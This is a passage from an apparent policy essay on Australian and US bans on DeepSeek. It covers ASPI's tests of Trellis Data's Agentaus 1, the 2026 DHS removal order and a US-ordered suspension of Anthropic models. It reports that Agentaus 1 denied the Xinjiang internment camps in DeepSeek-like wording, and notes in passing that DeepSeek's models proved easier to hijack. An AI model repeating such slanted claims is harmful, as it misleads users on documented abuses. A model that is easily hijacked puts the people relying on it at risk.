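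McKay could "still see a good argument" for a wider ban, but the existing ban already covers her main example, in which DeepSeek recognises a connection from a government device. Her worry about keystroke patterns would support a wider ban, but that argument has been weaker since DeepSeek denied collecting them.

An app-store ban might still put pressure on the company. DeepSeek changed several practices in South Korea while new downloads were suspended there, although the investigation alone may have prompted the changes. Cory Alpert, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, worked in the White House when President Biden banned TikTok from government devices. He supported Australia's device ban but was wary of extending it to the public. He wanted researchers to remain free to test DeepSeek's models and thought Australia needed to develop competitive alternatives.

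### Agentaus 1 and the limits of a ban on DeepSeek's products

In November 2026 Trellis Data, a Canberra company that has contracts with the Department of Defence and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, released an Australian alternative called Agentaus 1. The company promoted the model, which has 220 billion parameters, as "advancing Australia's sovereign AI capability". *Trellis Data*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' entry on the company in a government directory of AI companies, describes its Agentaus platform as a sovereign system hosted only in Australia and designed for users including government and defence.

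ASPI tested Agentaus 1 with both web search and reasoning mode switched off and its randomness set to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer. On subjects sensitive in China, the model refused some questions and answered others incorrectly, sometimes in almost exactly DeepSeek's words. It denied that internment camps existed in Xinjiang and called them "vocational training centers". When ASPI used the ordinary web version, where users cannot change those settings, the model did not repeat DeepSeek's exact wording.

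Trellis told Information Age that one of its models reuses DeepSeek's tokeniser, a tool that breaks text into pieces and gives each piece a number. It said this was standard industry practice and that the model it supplies to national security clients had never used the tokeniser. It did not comment on whether it had built Agentaus 1 on a DeepSeek model. Max Balafoutis of ASPI considered the tokeniser "strong, though not quite conclusive" evidence that Trellis had done so, because the tokeniser in an existing model is hard to replace.

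Trellis is right that a tokeniser contains no opinions, so the tokeniser can't explain the answers about Xinjiang. The company may have started from a DeepSeek model, as Balafoutis suspects. It could also have trained its own model on text generated by DeepSeek, which would pass on some of the same phrases. The tests make DeepSeek's influence likely but don't show how it came about.

Even if Trellis did use a DeepSeek model, prompts would not go to DeepSeek, because Agentaus 1 runs on Australian servers. The main reason for the 2025 ban would not apply, but a department could still receive slanted answers from a product it had chosen for being Australian. Seneviratne had already told Scimex that a complete ban was hard to enforce because anyone could host DeepSeek's model, though he thought the risk in that case might be low.

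### The American order of 2026

The United States has tried to extend its ban to products that other companies build with DeepSeek. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order, dated 24 July, for federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also applies to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Wong reported that the Australian ban covers products, applications and services made by DeepSeek itself.

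If Trellis did build Agentaus 1 on a DeepSeek model, the American order would probably exclude it from civilian agencies, but the Australian wording does not clearly do so. If Trellis reused only the tokeniser, even the American order might not exclude it, because a tokeniser may not count as an "implementation". The words "directly or indirectly" in the Victorian and South Australian rules might cover a DeepSeek component in another company's product. The exception in those rules for self-hosted models would not apply if the product ran on the supplier's servers.

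The broader American wording also needs a different justification. DHS warned that prompts could carry sensitive data to China, but a contractor that runs a DeepSeek model on its own American servers doesn't send prompts there. The only DHS warning that applies in that case is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Protect AI's clean result for the official R1 files is evidence against the malware claim, at least for that model. The government's tests better support the concern about vulnerabilities, because DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack.

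These products are also hard to find, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. DHS encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic until they had removed everything. Monitoring would reveal someone using DeepSeek's website, but a model inside a contractor's product need not contact DeepSeek. An agency would have to rely on what the supplier disclosed. Trellis, for example, disclosed the tokeniser in its published document about Agentaus 1.

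The American order lets an agency ask for an exception if removing DeepSeek would affect critical work, whereas Australia allows exemptions only for national security and regulatory purposes. Private businesses and individuals in the US can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The order also names no other Chinese developer, although three American security agencies had accused DeepSeek and five others in September of copying American models. That accusation was not about users' data, but it shows how many other suppliers a ban on one company does not cover.

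Australia's standing deny list of October 2025 makes it easier to add suppliers, but departments can't tell from a name on the list how to handle another company's product that contains part of a DeepSeek model.

### What if an ally cuts off access?

The bans are meant to stop a foreign government from obtaining data, but a foreign government can also cut off access to a service, as the United States showed in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026).

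Anthropic turned off both models for everyone within hours. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot (2026) explained in *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* that the order depended on citizenship, but cloud providers know only where their users are. They wrote that researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost access without warning. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

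Home Affairs had cleared Anthropic for government use, but that could not have kept its models running. *Australia just learned an old lesson from the AI age*, published in ASPI's The Strategist, compares the episode with the case of Huawei, when Australia considered who could disrupt the network and not just where the equipment was. The comparison is fair about control, but the harm is different. Losing a chatbot for under three weeks is obvious and temporary, while a foreign government could read a confidential draft without Australia ever knowing.

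The loss would matter more to an agency that had built its work around the model. Phil Laufenberg, chief AI officer at La Trobe University, warned that processes built this way "would break with precisely no warning at all", according to Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic's most advanced AI*. In October, AI experts and local technology companies that stood to benefit urged a Senate committee to support Australian AI built from the ground up, even if buying from local companies meant bypassing free trade agreements, according to Hendry (2026) in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*.

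The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* argues that such an effort would probably fail if the goal were to match the best models. Training a frontier model could cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027, and countries including France, Japan and South Korea have invested heavily without catching the American and Chinese leaders. ASPI (2026) reported that in August Charlton, by then an assistant minister, proposed using Australia's data-centre boom to gain a larger role in the AI industry. That might give Australia more bargaining power, but it would not stop Washington from issuing another order.

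A more modest precaution is for a department to keep a weaker model that it can run itself. No foreign government could switch off a copy already on Australian servers, and the model would only need to handle essential work during an interruption. DeepSeek's open-weight models could technically do this, but a government that has banned DeepSeek's own service could more easily justify using open-weight models from developers outside China.
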